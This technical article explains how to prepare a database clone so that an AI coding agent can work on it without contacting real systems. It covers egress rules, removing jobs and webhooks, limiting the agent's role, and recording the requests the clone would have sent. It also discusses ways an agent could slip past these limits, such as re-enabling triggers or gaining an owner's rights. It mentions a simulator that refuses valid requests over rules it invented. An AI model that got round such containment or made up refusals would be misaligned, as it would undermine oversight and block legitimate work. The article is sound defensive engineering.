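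If all outgoing connections from the clone are denied, the agent can still connect, run queries and receive results, but the database can't open a connection of its own. On Amazon's cloud, the usual tool is a security group, which tracks the connections it has allowed. According to AWS, replies to permitted incoming traffic can leave regardless of the outgoing rules.

Many platforms offer a list of allowed addresses that restricts only incoming connections. Supabase's *Network Restrictions* describes a setting for which addresses may connect to the database. Supabase's restore copies this setting to the new project, but the setting does not stop the clone's jobs from sending requests.

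Customers can limit the list in Neon's *IP Allow* to protected branches, and the agents' branches then accept connections from any address.

Incoming lists are still useful while an administrator prepares a clone, because the copied roles may accept production's passwords. According to PlanetScale's *IP restrictions*, if the only rule is for one role, PlanetScale rejects every other role from every address. A single rule for the administrator's role would therefore keep everyone else out. PlanetScale keeps these rules in the database's settings, so the administrator needs to check first that the rule won't also lock customers out of production.

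### Which platforms let customers restrict outgoing traffic

Amazon RDS blocks all incoming traffic by default and allows outgoing traffic to any destination, according to AWS's *Determining who can connect to your Amazon RDS DB instance*. Customers can change the outgoing rules, but AWS's advice could lead them to think it is pointless. AWS's *Controlling access with security groups* explains that outgoing rules typically don't apply to a database because they matter only when it acts as a client, and gives the example of an Oracle database with links to other databases.

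A PostgreSQL clone also acts as a client when it uses a foreign table or calls Lambda. AWS's *Troubleshooting access to Amazon S3* tells customers whose exports fail to check the outgoing rules, so these rules affect what the database can send. According to AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic*, customers can remove all of a database's outgoing rules unless it acts as a client. Since the aim is to stop the clone from acting as a client, its security group should start with no outgoing rules.

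The restore command can set both the security group and the server settings:

```
aws rds restore-db-instance-from-db-snapshot \
  --db-instance-identifier shop-clone \
  --db-snapshot-identifier shop-nightly \
  --vpc-security-group-ids <group without outgoing rules> \
  --db-parameter-group-name <group with the workers off>
```

Changing them after the restore would leave a period in which the clone's jobs could run and reach the internet.

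On Azure, a customer can place the database inside a virtual network and filter its outgoing traffic with a network security group. According to Microsoft's *Network with private access (virtual network integration) for Azure Database for PostgreSQL*, the filter must still allow traffic on port 5432 within the database's subnet (a section of the network) and traffic to Azure Storage, where the service archives its logs.

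A clone in production's subnet could still reach production over port 5432, PostgreSQL's usual port, through a subscription, a foreign table or dblink. The clone needs its own subnet, with a rule that blocks traffic to production's subnet. The customer has to choose the subnet before creating the clone, because Microsoft doesn't allow an existing server to move to another one.

Some database services block outgoing internet connections until a customer enables them. Google Cloud's *Connect using public IP* describes outgoing public addresses for AlloyDB, Google's PostgreSQL-compatible database, as an option separate from incoming access. Alibaba Cloud's *Use an ApsaraDB RDS for PostgreSQL instance to access an external database* tells customers to set up a NAT gateway, which gives a private network a shared public address, and add an entry for outgoing traffic. If that entry covers a whole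 subnet, a clone later created in the subnet gets the same access.

Snowflake comes closest to providing the network controls a clone needs. It puts each new PostgreSQL server in a separate private network, and the customer can attach a policy with rules for outgoing traffic while creating the server. Snowflake's example policy allows a foreign-data wrapper to reach one office database. The rules accept only IPv4 addresses, not hostnames.

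| Service | Outgoing traffic by default | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS | Open to every destination | Outgoing rules of the security group |
| Azure, inside a virtual network | Depends on the network's rules | A network security group, with exceptions for port 5432 and Azure Storage |
| AlloyDB | No public outgoing address | A switch for public outgoing addresses |
| ApsaraDB RDS for PostgreSQL | No internet access | A NAT gateway with an outgoing entry |
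| Snowflake Postgres | Needs a rule or a private connection | Outgoing rules for IPv4 addresses |

The lists that Supabase, Neon and PlanetScale offer aren't a substitute for any of these. Unless the company's support staff confirm that a clone can't reach the internet, customers should assume it can and remove whatever could use that connection.

### Gaps in a closed network

A clone behind a strict network rule may still be able to look up names through DNS, the system that turns a name such as `courier.example` into a numeric address. According to AWS's *Understanding Amazon DNS*, security groups and network ACLs, which both filter network traffic, cannot block traffic to Amazon's DNS server.

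A DNS lookup can leak data. If a function looks up `anna-smith.example.com`, whoever runs the name server for `example.com` receives the text "anna-smith". AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes a filter that can limit lookups to an approved list. The filter checks only names, so a connection to a numeric address bypasses it. A clone on AWS therefore needs both this filter and the security group. On a company's own server, it is simpler to block DNS completely and put the test services' names in the machine's hosts file.

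Security groups don't filter requests for EC2 instance metadata, which programs on an Amazon virtual machine use to get the credentials of the machine's IAM role. If the clone runs on such a machine, the machine shouldn't have a role attached.

Test services whose IP addresses change are hard to allow by address. For these, AWS recommends a firewall that reads the host name from the start of an HTTPS connection. This method doesn't suit database connections. Vercel, which hosts sandboxes for agents, explains that a PostgreSQL client opens an unencrypted connection before switching to encryption, so the host name isn't available when the firewall checks for it. Vercel had to add special handling before its sandboxes could reach PostgreSQL databases by name. For a test warehouse, it is easier to allow a fixed address and port.

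A clone with no internet access may still reach everything inside the company through private network links. According to Google's documentation, as quoted by a user in *Supabase Foreign Data Wrapper help*, postgres_fdw can connect two Cloud SQL databases with private addresses on the same network. A clone restored next to production has this kind of route. AWS states that its private endpoints, which connect a network to services such as S3, grant full access by default. A clone is safest on its own network, with no link to production's.

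Some external systems accept requests only from approved IP addresses. For example, Google Cloud's *Connection overview* suggests adding AlloyDB's outgoing addresses to an external database's allow list. If the shop's clone shares a NAT gateway with production, its requests reach the warehouse from an address that is already approved. If the clone has its own outgoing address, the warehouse rejects its requests, and the warehouse's logs show which ones came from the clone.

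A network rule for the database server doesn't restrict the machine where the agent runs, so an agent that reads a live payment key in the clone could use it from that machine. OpenAI recommends setting network rules according to where each connection starts, because some of an agent's tools connect from the customer's environment and others from OpenAI's servers. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox whose outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that enforces the rules. The proxy controls requests from the agent's own commands, but it can't stop a database server outside the sandbox from sending one.

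### What the agent's role may do

| The agent's role should not have | With it, the agent could |
|---|---|
| Superuser rights | Change settings, read every secret and run programs on the server |
| Membership in copied roles or in `pg_execute_server_program` | Use those roles' rights, or run programs |
| Access to the `cron` schema | Schedule a new job |
| Functions that send requests, or pg_net's queue table | Call outside services |
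| Access to Vault's decrypted view | Read stored keys |
| `USAGE` on foreign servers or wrappers | Create new foreign tables or change its own remote login |
| Membership in `pg_create_subscription` | Subscribe to another database |

Without `USAGE` on a foreign server, the agent can still read and write an existing foreign table if an administrator grants it access to that table. It can therefore work with `shipments` but can't connect the clone to anything new.

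PostgreSQL adds privileges together and cannot deny one role a privilege that every role has. Revoking a privilege from `agent` therefore has no effect if `PUBLIC`, which stands for all roles, also has it. This could easily happen with pg_net. After psteinroe (2022) reported a problem with its permissions, a maintainer proposed granting them to `PUBLIC` and cited pg_cron as a precedent. An administrator should check both extensions for privileges granted to `PUBLIC`.

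Revoking too much access can make ordinary writes fail. In *Supabase Webhook causes ‘permission denied for schema net’ error*, a Supabase user, drennz, set up a webhook for Telegram notifications and then couldn't insert rows into the table. The webhook's function had no access to pg_net's schema, so the insert failed. In the shop's clone, the same mistake would stop the agent from updating `orders`. The agent should therefore keep access to the replacements for pg_net's functions, which send nothing.

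Migrations make it harder to stop an agent from re-enabling what an administrator has disabled. To add a column, the agent has to own the table, and a table's owner can also turn a disabled trigger back on. The agent might do this by accident, because a migration that loads a lot of data often disables the triggers first and enables them all at the end. If an administrator has replaced the function that sends the request, the trigger is harmless whether it is on or off. For the same reason, deleting scheduled jobs and subscriptions is better than deactivating them.

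The agent also must not have access to the hosting account. With a key to that account, it could turn on pg_cron for a PlanetScale branch or, given the right privileges, attach a different network policy to a Snowflake server.

### Functions that run with their owner's rights

A `security definer` function runs with its owner's rights, and in a physical copy the owner may well be a superuser.

Suppose the shop has a `security definer` function called `resend_pickup`, which uses dblink to update the warehouse. The agent has no right to use dblink, but by default every role may call a new function. If the agent calls `resend_pickup`, the function runs with its owner's rights and the update goes through.

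Revoking the right to call the function would solve this for `resend_pickup` but not for a trigger's function, because PostgreSQL checks that right when somebody creates the trigger, not each time it fires. The agent can therefore set off a function that it cannot call directly.

pg_net's own request functions are another example. Supabase documents them as `security definer`, so a role that may call them doesn't need access to the queue table. Locking the table alone wouldn't stop the agent from queuing requests.

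An agent can also gain a superuser's rights by accident. If `resend_pickup` calls a helper function that formats addresses, and the agent rewrites that helper in an ordinary migration, the new code runs with those rights whenever `resend_pickup` calls it.

This query lists the functions to review:

```sql
select oid::regprocedure as function, proowner::regrole as owner
from pg_proc
where prosecdef;
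```

If a function runs with its owner's rights, an administrator can switch it to the caller's rights, give it to an owner with few rights, or replace it. Switching to the caller's rights can break a trigger that reads a secret, so replacing that trigger's function is often better. Views need the same review because they normally read their tables with the view owner's rights. A view of `vault.decrypted_secrets` can expose keys to an agent that has no access to Vault.

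### The shop's clone

This script prepares a physical copy of the shop's database on a Linux machine that runs nothing else. It assumes that pg_cron is installed in the shop's database and that a test warehouse exists at `10.9.0.20`.

```sh
# 1. Block outgoing connections, but let replies through
nft add table inet clone
nft add chain inet clone out \
  '{ type filter hook output priority 0; policy drop; }'
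nft add rule inet clone out oif lo accept
nft add rule inet clone out ct state established,related accept

# 2. Start without job or replication workers,
#    and accept only local connections for now
pg_ctl start -D /srv/shop-clone -o "-c listen_addresses= \
  -c shared_preload_libraries=pg_stat_statements \
  -c max_logical_replication_workers=0"
```

Command-line options override the copied configuration files, including settings saved with `ALTER SYSTEM`. Every later start needs the worker options too.

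```sql
-- 3. Neutralise, as a superuser in the shop's database
begin;
create or replace function net.http_post(
  url text,
  body jsonb default '{}',
  params jsonb default '{}',
  headers jsonb default '{}',
  timeout_milliseconds int default 2000
) returns bigint language sql as 'select 0::bigint';
-- Replace net.http_get and net.http_delete in the same way

set local session_replication_role = replica;
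delete from cron.job;
delete from cron.job_run_details;
set local session_replication_role = origin;

alter subscription stock_feed disable;
alter subscription stock_feed set (slot_name = none);
drop subscription stock_feed;

alter server warehouse options (set host '10.9.0.20');
drop user mapping for shop_app server warehouse;
commit;

-- 4. Replace the secrets
create or replace trigger courier_pickup
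after insert or update on orders
for each row execute function supabase_functions.http_request(
  'https://courier.invalid', 'POST', '{}', '{}', '1000');

update app_settings set value = '<test key>'
where name = 'payment_key';
vacuum full app_settings;
alter role shop_app password '<new password>';
```

The script uses `replica` mode to delete the jobs because pg_cron's trigger on `cron.job` may fail when the server hasn't loaded the extension. It recreates `courier_pickup` because the old definition contained the courier's address and key. If the shop also stores customers' accounting tokens or queued emails, the script needs to clear those as well.

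```sh
# 4, continued. Open the route to the test warehouse only
nft add rule inet clone out ip daddr 10.9.0.20 tcp dport 5432 accept
```

```sql
-- 5. Create the agent's role
create role agent login password '<new password>';
grant usage, create on schema public to agent;
grant usage on schema net to agent;  -- for the replacements
revoke all on all tables in schema net from public;
revoke all on schema cron from public;

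alter table orders owner to agent;   -- repeat for the other tables
grant select, insert, update, delete on shipments to agent;
create user mapping for agent server warehouse
  options (user 'clone_agent', password '<test password>');
```

The administrator now runs the tests over the local connection. If they pass, the administrator restarts the server so that it listens on a network address, allows only the agent's role to connect remotely, and hands over the connection string.

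An agent can then repeat its earlier work safely. Filling in the gift-note column calls the replacement function 40,000 times, but that function sends nothing. The clean-up script deletes rows from the test warehouse. The billing job no longer exists, so nothing charges invoice 1001 a second time.

### The prepared parent

Running the whole procedure for every session would be too slow for a platform that creates clones in 200 milliseconds. The platform can instead neutralise one copy, the prepared parent, and branch every agent's clone from it. Each branch starts with the harmless functions, the replaced keys and no scheduled jobs.

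This also limits the race between startup and clean-up to once per refresh. In the earlier example, 200 clones a day led to about 50 stray runs of an every-minute job. Preparing one parent a night would lead to about one stray run every four nights, and starting the parent with the workers off prevents those runs as well.

A branch doesn't necessarily inherit its parent's server settings or network rules. It might therefore start a scheduler, but the scheduler has nothing to run if the parent's job table is empty. The platform still has to apply the egress rule to each branch. It should also give the agent's role a new password on each branch, or one agent could log in to another's clone.

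On Neon, marking the parent branch as protected gives its clones new database passwords. Neon also prevents anyone from deleting or resetting a protected branch. To refresh the data, the platform can instead prepare a second parent, create new clones from it, and remove the first parent after its last clone expires.

Anything, the company whose agent builds applications, has a similar arrangement with its development database, but Lowe describes two practices that would be risky with a prepared parent. Each agent session also has a connection to the development branch, and the platform merges the agent's finished branch back into it. If an agent added a webhook for a test, the merge would copy it into the parent, and every later clone would inherit it. It is safer to export the migration from the clone as a script and leave the parent unchanged.

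The main drawback of a prepared parent is that its data is out of date. Suppose the shop copies production at 02:00 every night and needs 40 minutes to prepare the copy. A clone's data is between 40 minutes and 24 hours 40 minutes old, or about 12 hours 40 minutes on average. An agent investigating a complaint about this morning's order won't find it. Refreshing every hour would cut the average to 1 hour 10 minutes, but the shop would have to run and check the preparation 24 times a day.

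An old table structure can matter more than old rows. If the shop adds a column to production at 10:00, an agent that starts at 11:00 on a clone of the older parent tests its migration against tables that no longer match production. The shop can prepare a new parent after each change to the table structure. Applying the production migration to the existing parent is quicker, but it may bring back a webhook or a job, so the shop then has to run the clean-up again.

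### When the platform starts jobs before anyone can intervene

Supabase's restore into a new project doesn't allow the first two steps of the procedure. The new project can't serve as a prepared parent even if it is cleaned afterwards, because Supabase says a project created this way can't currently be the source of another restore.

One solution is to load an edited logical dump. PostgreSQL's tools can list a dump's contents and restore only the chosen items:

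```sh
pg_dump -Fc -f shop.dump shop
pg_restore -l shop.dump > shop.list
# Put a semicolon in front of each unwanted line in shop.list
pg_restore -L shop.list -d shop_clone shop.dump
```

For the shop, the unwanted lines include the data of `cron.job`, the trigger `courier_pickup`, the subscription `stock_feed`, and the foreign server `warehouse` with everything that depends on it. Keys stored in ordinary tables still need replacing after the load. The edited list can be reused, but a job or webhook added since then won't be marked as unwanted, so each new dump must be compared with the last one.

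If the database is too large to dump and reload regularly, the shop could instead restore a physical backup on a server it controls, where it can change the settings before the first start. Or it could use a development database with invented customers, as long as that database has no live keys or addresses. A development database is often enough for an agent that only writes migrations, though a small set of invented rows may not reveal that a migration takes an hour on the real table.

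### When an agent may write freely

An agent's writes to a clone can affect other systems, depending on what the clone contains and where it can connect. Upsun argues that teams needn't debate an agent's permissions in a copied environment, because the worst outcome there is a broken copy, but this is true only if the copy can't affect anything else.

| | No outgoing features | Outgoing features, egress blocked | Outgoing features, egress open |
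|---|---|---|---|
| What the clone contains | No jobs, sending functions, subscriptions or foreign tables | Some of these, but the network allows only named test services | Some of these, with a route to live systems |
| First start | Normal start, if the source never had these features | Workers off | Workers off |
| Clean-up | Queued tasks, if the agent will run the application | All known features, so that tests don't fail on blocked requests | All features, including any that nobody has listed |
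| Secrets | Replace all live keys | Replace all live keys | Replace all live keys |
| Agent's role | No superuser rights and no right to install extensions | All the limits in this section | All the limits in this section |
| The agent's own machine | Outgoing traffic limited | Outgoing traffic limited | Outgoing traffic limited |
| Is free writing defensible? | Yes, once the tests pass | Yes, once the tests pass | No, only scripts that a person has reviewed |

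If the clone's egress is open, a courier trigger that the clean-up missed still sends a van, and searching the catalogs can't rule out a missed trigger. So open egress is unsuitable when an agent can write freely to the clone, even after a careful clean-up.

A customer whose platform can't block outgoing traffic can still reach the first column by dropping pg_net, http, dblink and the foreign-data wrappers from the prepared parent, along with the triggers and functions that use them. The agent then can't test the courier webhook or anything involving `shipments`. That is acceptable for most migrations, and a person can test the others separately.

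## Checking that the clone is closed and recording what it would have sent

A clone that passes its tests today may fail them after the next refresh. Suppose the shop's clean-up script is complete on Monday. On Tuesday a developer adds a trigger in production that texts customers when an order changes, and stores the text-message company's key in a new table. That night's refresh copies both. On Wednesday the clean-up script runs without an error but leaves both in place, because nothing in it refers to them.

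The team has to examine the clone itself after each refresh. It can compare the clone's catalogs with an approved list, try to connect from the clone to an address the team controls, and read the logs at both ends of the clone's connections.

### The catalog inventory

After the clean-up, the platform runs an inventory of everything in the clone that could have a side effect. If any result fails, the platform doesn't hand over the clone.

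| Catalog or table | Question | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| `pg_trigger`, `pg_event_trigger` | Which triggers exist, and what do they call? | A trigger that is new, missing or changed |
| `pg_proc` | Has a function's code or owner changed? | A function that differs from the approved version |
| `pg_extension` | Which extensions are installed? | An extension that nobody approved |
| `cron.job` | Are any scheduled jobs left? | Any row |
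| `pg_subscription` | Are any subscriptions left? | Any row |
| `pg_foreign_server`, `pg_user_mappings` | Where do foreign tables lead, and with which login? | Any address or account outside the test systems |
| `pg_roles`, `pg_auth_members` | What may the agent's role do? | Superuser rights, or membership in a copied role |
| `pg_settings`, `pg_stat_activity` | Are the job and replication workers off? | A running scheduler or apply worker |
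| Queue and settings tables | Are there waiting tasks or live keys? | Any waiting task, or a key that isn't the test key |

For triggers and functions, the comparison is easiest with fingerprints, short codes that change whenever the definition does:

```sql
select 'trigger' as kind,
       tgrelid::regclass::text || '.' || tgname as name,
       md5(pg_get_triggerdef(oid) || tgenabled::text) as fingerprint
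from pg_trigger where not tgisinternal
union all
select 'function', oid::regprocedure::text,
       md5(pg_get_functiondef(oid) || proowner::regrole::text)
from pg_proc
where prokind <> 'a' and pronamespace <> 'pg_catalog'::regnamespace
order by 1, 2;
```

On Wednesday the text-message trigger would appear as a row that isn't on the approved list. A missing row matters too, because a rehearsal on a clone that lacks one of production's triggers is misleading.

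Searching the code for addresses is a weaker check. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_trigger*, the catalog stores a trigger's arguments in a separate binary column, so a search of function code misses a webhook address passed as an argument, although `pg_get_triggerdef` prints it. No text search finds an address that a function assembles when it runs, as the webhook function Supabase recommends does with the address stored in Vault.

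PostgreSQL can't list every function that calls `net.http_post`. According to its *Dependency Tracking* documentation, the server records what a function's body uses only if the body is in the newer SQL-standard style, which PL/pgSQL trigger functions don't use.

A function's fingerprint also stays the same when somebody changes the address it reads from Vault or a settings table, so the inventory has to check those values separately.

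### A request that should fail

To test the network, the team sets up a listener on an address it controls and tries to reach it from the clone's server:

```sh
nc -zv -w 5 203.0.113.10 443
```

When the team tries to reach the listener from the clone, the attempt should time out and the listener's log should stay empty. The team then runs the same command from a machine with an open route, where it should succeed. Without this second run, the team couldn't tell a closed network from a broken listener.

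Running this test under the agent's role can hide an open network, because a permission error stops the request before it reaches the network. Calling `net.http_post` can also hide an open network once a harmless replacement for the function is in place. On a hosted service without access to the server's shell, an administrator can try a dblink connection to the listener instead.

A second listener, on port 5432 in production's subnet, tests the internal route. To test DNS, the team can look up a made-up name under a domain whose name server it runs, then check whether the query reached that server.

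Each attempt tests only one address and port at one moment. A network that blocks the listener may still allow connections to the payment company's host, where a live key would work. Testing each branch would also take five seconds, which is too long for a platform that makes clones in 200 milliseconds. The platform could instead put every clone on one closed network and test that network regularly.

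### Logs at both ends

On the shop's clone, one more firewall rule records whatever the earlier rules didn't allow:

```sh
nft add rule inet clone out 'log prefix "clone-egress "'
```

Blocked attempts in this log reveal senders that the clean-up missed. The log gives the address and port but not the table or the message. You can't use it to count requests, because the operating system retries a blocked connection several times. A log with no blocked attempts may only mean that a monthly job hasn't come due yet.

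For subscriptions, the team should look at the publisher, which in the shop is the stock database:

```sql
select r.client_addr, r.application_name, s.slot_name, r.backend_start
from pg_stat_replication r
left join pg_replication_slots s on s.active_pid = r.pid;
```

A row with the clone's address means the clone has failed the check. According to a proposed addition to the PostgreSQL manual, the view has one row for each process that sends changes to a directly connected client, including a subscriber's apply worker. It shows only current connections, so a clone that the publisher keeps rejecting will probably not appear. Those rejections are in the publisher's server log. If the clone and production share a NAT gateway, both appear under the same address.

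### What a silent clone hides

A clone that passes these tests can't contact customers, but it also doesn't show what a change would send in production. Suppose an agent writes a migration that standardises the status of 50,000 old orders. In the clone, the update finishes in seconds and the migration's own tests pass. A reviewer who sees only the changed rows approves it. In production, the webhook on `orders` then sends the courier 50,000 notices.

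The rehearsal used realistic data but left out the migration's most expensive consequence. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call database branching "necessary but not sufficient" for agents, partly because agents also use outside services. They suggest that these services offer versioned interfaces, or that the agent's environment approximate them by replaying or simulating their replies.

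### A function that records requests

The simplest way to keep the missing information is to make the replacement for `net.http_post` write each request to a table. Supabase publishes a wrapper for pg_net that logs the method, address and body of every request so that failed ones can be retried. That wrapper still sends the request, but the shop's version doesn't:

```sql
create role recorder;
create schema rehearsal authorization recorder;
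create table rehearsal.outgoing (
  id bigint generated always as identity,
  logged_at timestamptz default clock_timestamp(),
  url text, body jsonb, source_table text, called_from text
);
alter table rehearsal.outgoing owner to recorder;

create or replace function net.http_post(
  url text,
  body jsonb default '{}',
  params jsonb default '{}',
  headers jsonb default '{}',
  timeout_milliseconds int default 2000
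) returns bigint language plpgsql
security definer set search_path = '' as $$
declare
  stack text;
  new_id bigint;
begin
  get diagnostics stack = pg_context;
  insert into rehearsal.outgoing (url, body, source_table, called_from)
  values (url, body, body->>'table', stack)
  returning id into new_id;
  return new_id;
end $$;
alter function net.http_post(text, jsonb, jsonb, jsonb, int)
  owner to recorder;
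```

Supabase's webhooks put the table's name in the body, so the function can read it from there. For other callers, `called_from` holds the chain of functions that led to the request. The function leaves the headers out of the log because they often contain keys. It runs with the rights of `recorder`, a role that owns only the log and this function, so the agent can add entries by causing requests but can't edit or delete them.

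The shop should give each service its own dummy address, such as `courier.invalid` and `sms.invalid`. Otherwise nobody can tell from the log which company would have received each request.

A rollback also removes the log entries. This matches pg_net's behaviour but not the http extension's, so a replacement for the http extension's functions should write to the server's log with `RAISE LOG`, whose lines remain after a rollback.

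### A report of 50,000 order notices

The agent now runs the status migration on a clone with the recording function, and the platform summarises the log:

```sql
select url, source_table, count(*) as requests,
       count(*) filter (
         where body->'record' = body->'old_record') as unchanged
from rehearsal.outgoing
group by url, source_table;
```

| Address | Table | Requests | Row unchanged |
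|---|---|---|---|
| `https://courier.invalid` | `orders` | 50,000 | 38,000 |

The last column shows that 38,000 orders already had the right status, but the script rewrote them anyway. Adding a condition to the `UPDATE` reduces the notices to 12,000. The reviewer then asks whether the courier needs notices about a change of wording in old orders. It doesn't, so the agent disables the courier trigger at the start of the migration's transaction and enables it again at the end. PostgreSQL makes other writes to `orders` wait until that transaction finishes, so no new order goes through without its notice. A second rehearsal records no requests.

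The summary should be short, because people tend to approve what they are shown. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code. A reviewer is more likely to notice that the log has 50,000 entries if the summary gives that number on one line than if they are shown the whole log.

The platform should also attach the summary to the migration without waiting for the agent to ask for it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) distinguishes agents that only have access to a prediction tool from those whose actions a guard checks, since an agent with access may never use the tool.

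A rehearsal's numbers also go out of date. If the shop had wanted to send the 12,000 notices, production might have had 12,150 matching orders by the afternoon. The production script can therefore count its requests in pg_net's queue before committing, and roll back if there are too many. The limit needs to allow some increase over the rehearsal's count. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a simple version check flags harmless changes as well as those that make an action unsafe.

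### Mail catchers, test modes and proxies

The recording function records only what the database sends through it. If the agent also starts the application, emails and charges can leave by other routes. A mail catcher, which is a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them, can record the emails. A recording proxy can record web requests, including those that make charges, and return a prepared answer to each.

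| Recorder | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording function | Address, body and calling table | Requests from the application or through other functions |
| Mail catcher | Complete emails with their recipients | Whether the real recipients' servers would accept them |
| Payment company's test mode | Test charges and the company's own replies | Charges to customers who don't exist in test mode |
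| Recording proxy | Web requests from the database and the application | Other protocols, and encrypted contents unless the clone trusts the proxy's certificate |

The clone's egress rule has to allow traffic to the recorders, and the recorders need closed networks of their own. A mail catcher that can forward messages may deliver everything it has caught if somebody changes one setting.

### When the next step needs a reply

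A recorded request shows what the shop would have asked for, but not what would have happened next. The design of *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking workflows written by AI, makes the same distinction by treating a waiting message as an intention and adding the provider's result to the record only after somebody has observed it. The shop's report would not show, for example, whether the courier would have rejected half the notices or texted every customer about a new collection.

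The missing reply can also stop a rehearsal early. Suppose the courier normally returns a collection number, which the application prints on a label and sends to the warehouse. Without the number, the application can't do either, so the log never shows the message to the warehouse. Some exchanges can't be rehearsed this way at all. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a negotiation, where an agent can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer.

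An invented reply keeps the rehearsal going, but it may be wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with the real ones on 50 recorded interactions with Lark, an office application. A basic language-model simulator had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 53.3%. It often rejected valid requests because of rules it had made up, and it returned generic errors instead of Lark's own. An agent in a clone could respond to such an error by changing code that works in production.

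Better simulators distort test results less. *Gecko* (2026) had a language model judge whether tasks had succeeded. The model recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a simulator on more than 7,000 web services and reports outcomes comparable to those with real services. These are averages over many services, so they don't show how well a simulator would imitate one small courier's service.

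Replaying real replies is safer when the shop has them. *Firefly* (2026) answers an agent's calls from a set of recorded replies. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. When no recorded call was similar enough, the simulator returned an error instead of inventing an answer. The shop could build a small set of recorded replies from production's `net._http_response` table, which keeps the status, headers and content of recent replies. Whether a reply is recorded or invented, the recorder should mark it as simulated so that neither the agent nor the reviewer mistakes a made-up collection number for a real booking.

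### Customer data in the log

Each recorded body in the shop's example contains the old and new versions of an order, including the customer's name and address. At 2 KB each, 50,000 bodies add up to 100 MB of personal data in a table that no masking tool is set up to cover. The log can also contain details from systems that the agent has no permission to read, if a trigger's function reads them with its owner's rights.

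The agent and the reviewer usually need only the counts and one or two masked examples. The full log should stay in the clone and be deleted with it. If it were written to the prepared parent, every later branch would inherit it.

### Research on holding actions until approval

Several research groups have built systems that delay or rehearse an agent's actions, but none of the studies described here measured side effects from a database clone. The closest work is DAPLab's *BranchBench*, a benchmark for database branching that measures speed, storage and whether branches keep their data separate. Ang and colleagues report that none of the five systems whose performance they tested, including Neon and Tiger, completed the benchmark.

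Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in a snapshot of the agent's workspace with the network off, and records file changes, output and attempted connections. A language model then reads a short report and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, and on 102 harmless copies of the same tasks.

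| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented slightly more harm but blocked most of the harmless work. For a clone, this favours recording real requests over asking a model to predict them. In one of the study's examples, a migration command also dropped three tables, and Caper caught this because the database file shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB. That database was a small file in the agent's workspace, without webhooks or jobs. Wu and colleagues also note that a tool may behave differently the next time it runs, and suggest handling network requests with a recording proxy that returns placeholder replies.

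Another approach is to hold the real action until somebody approves it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts outgoing messages in an "effect outbox" and releases them only after checking the whole task. The system stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky test workflows, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences. When the testers approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

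Cordon controls only the operations that pass through it. An agent's SQL update passes through Cordon, but the webhook that the update sets off starts inside the database server, where Cordon can't hold it back. An agent platform with such an outbox would therefore still need the recording function in the clone.

Services could help by offering dry runs, which report what a request would do without doing it, or reservations that expire. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. None of the standard's four labels for a tool's behaviour can indicate that it supports a dry run, and about a quarter of the tools had no labels.

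The platform should keep the evidence with each reviewer's decision. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that an approval log may record the outcome but not what the reviewer saw. For the shop's migration, the record should include the exact script, the time the database was copied, the summary of requests and any simulated replies. If the courier later receives 50,000 notices, the shop can check whether the rehearsal missed them or somebody changed the script after the review.
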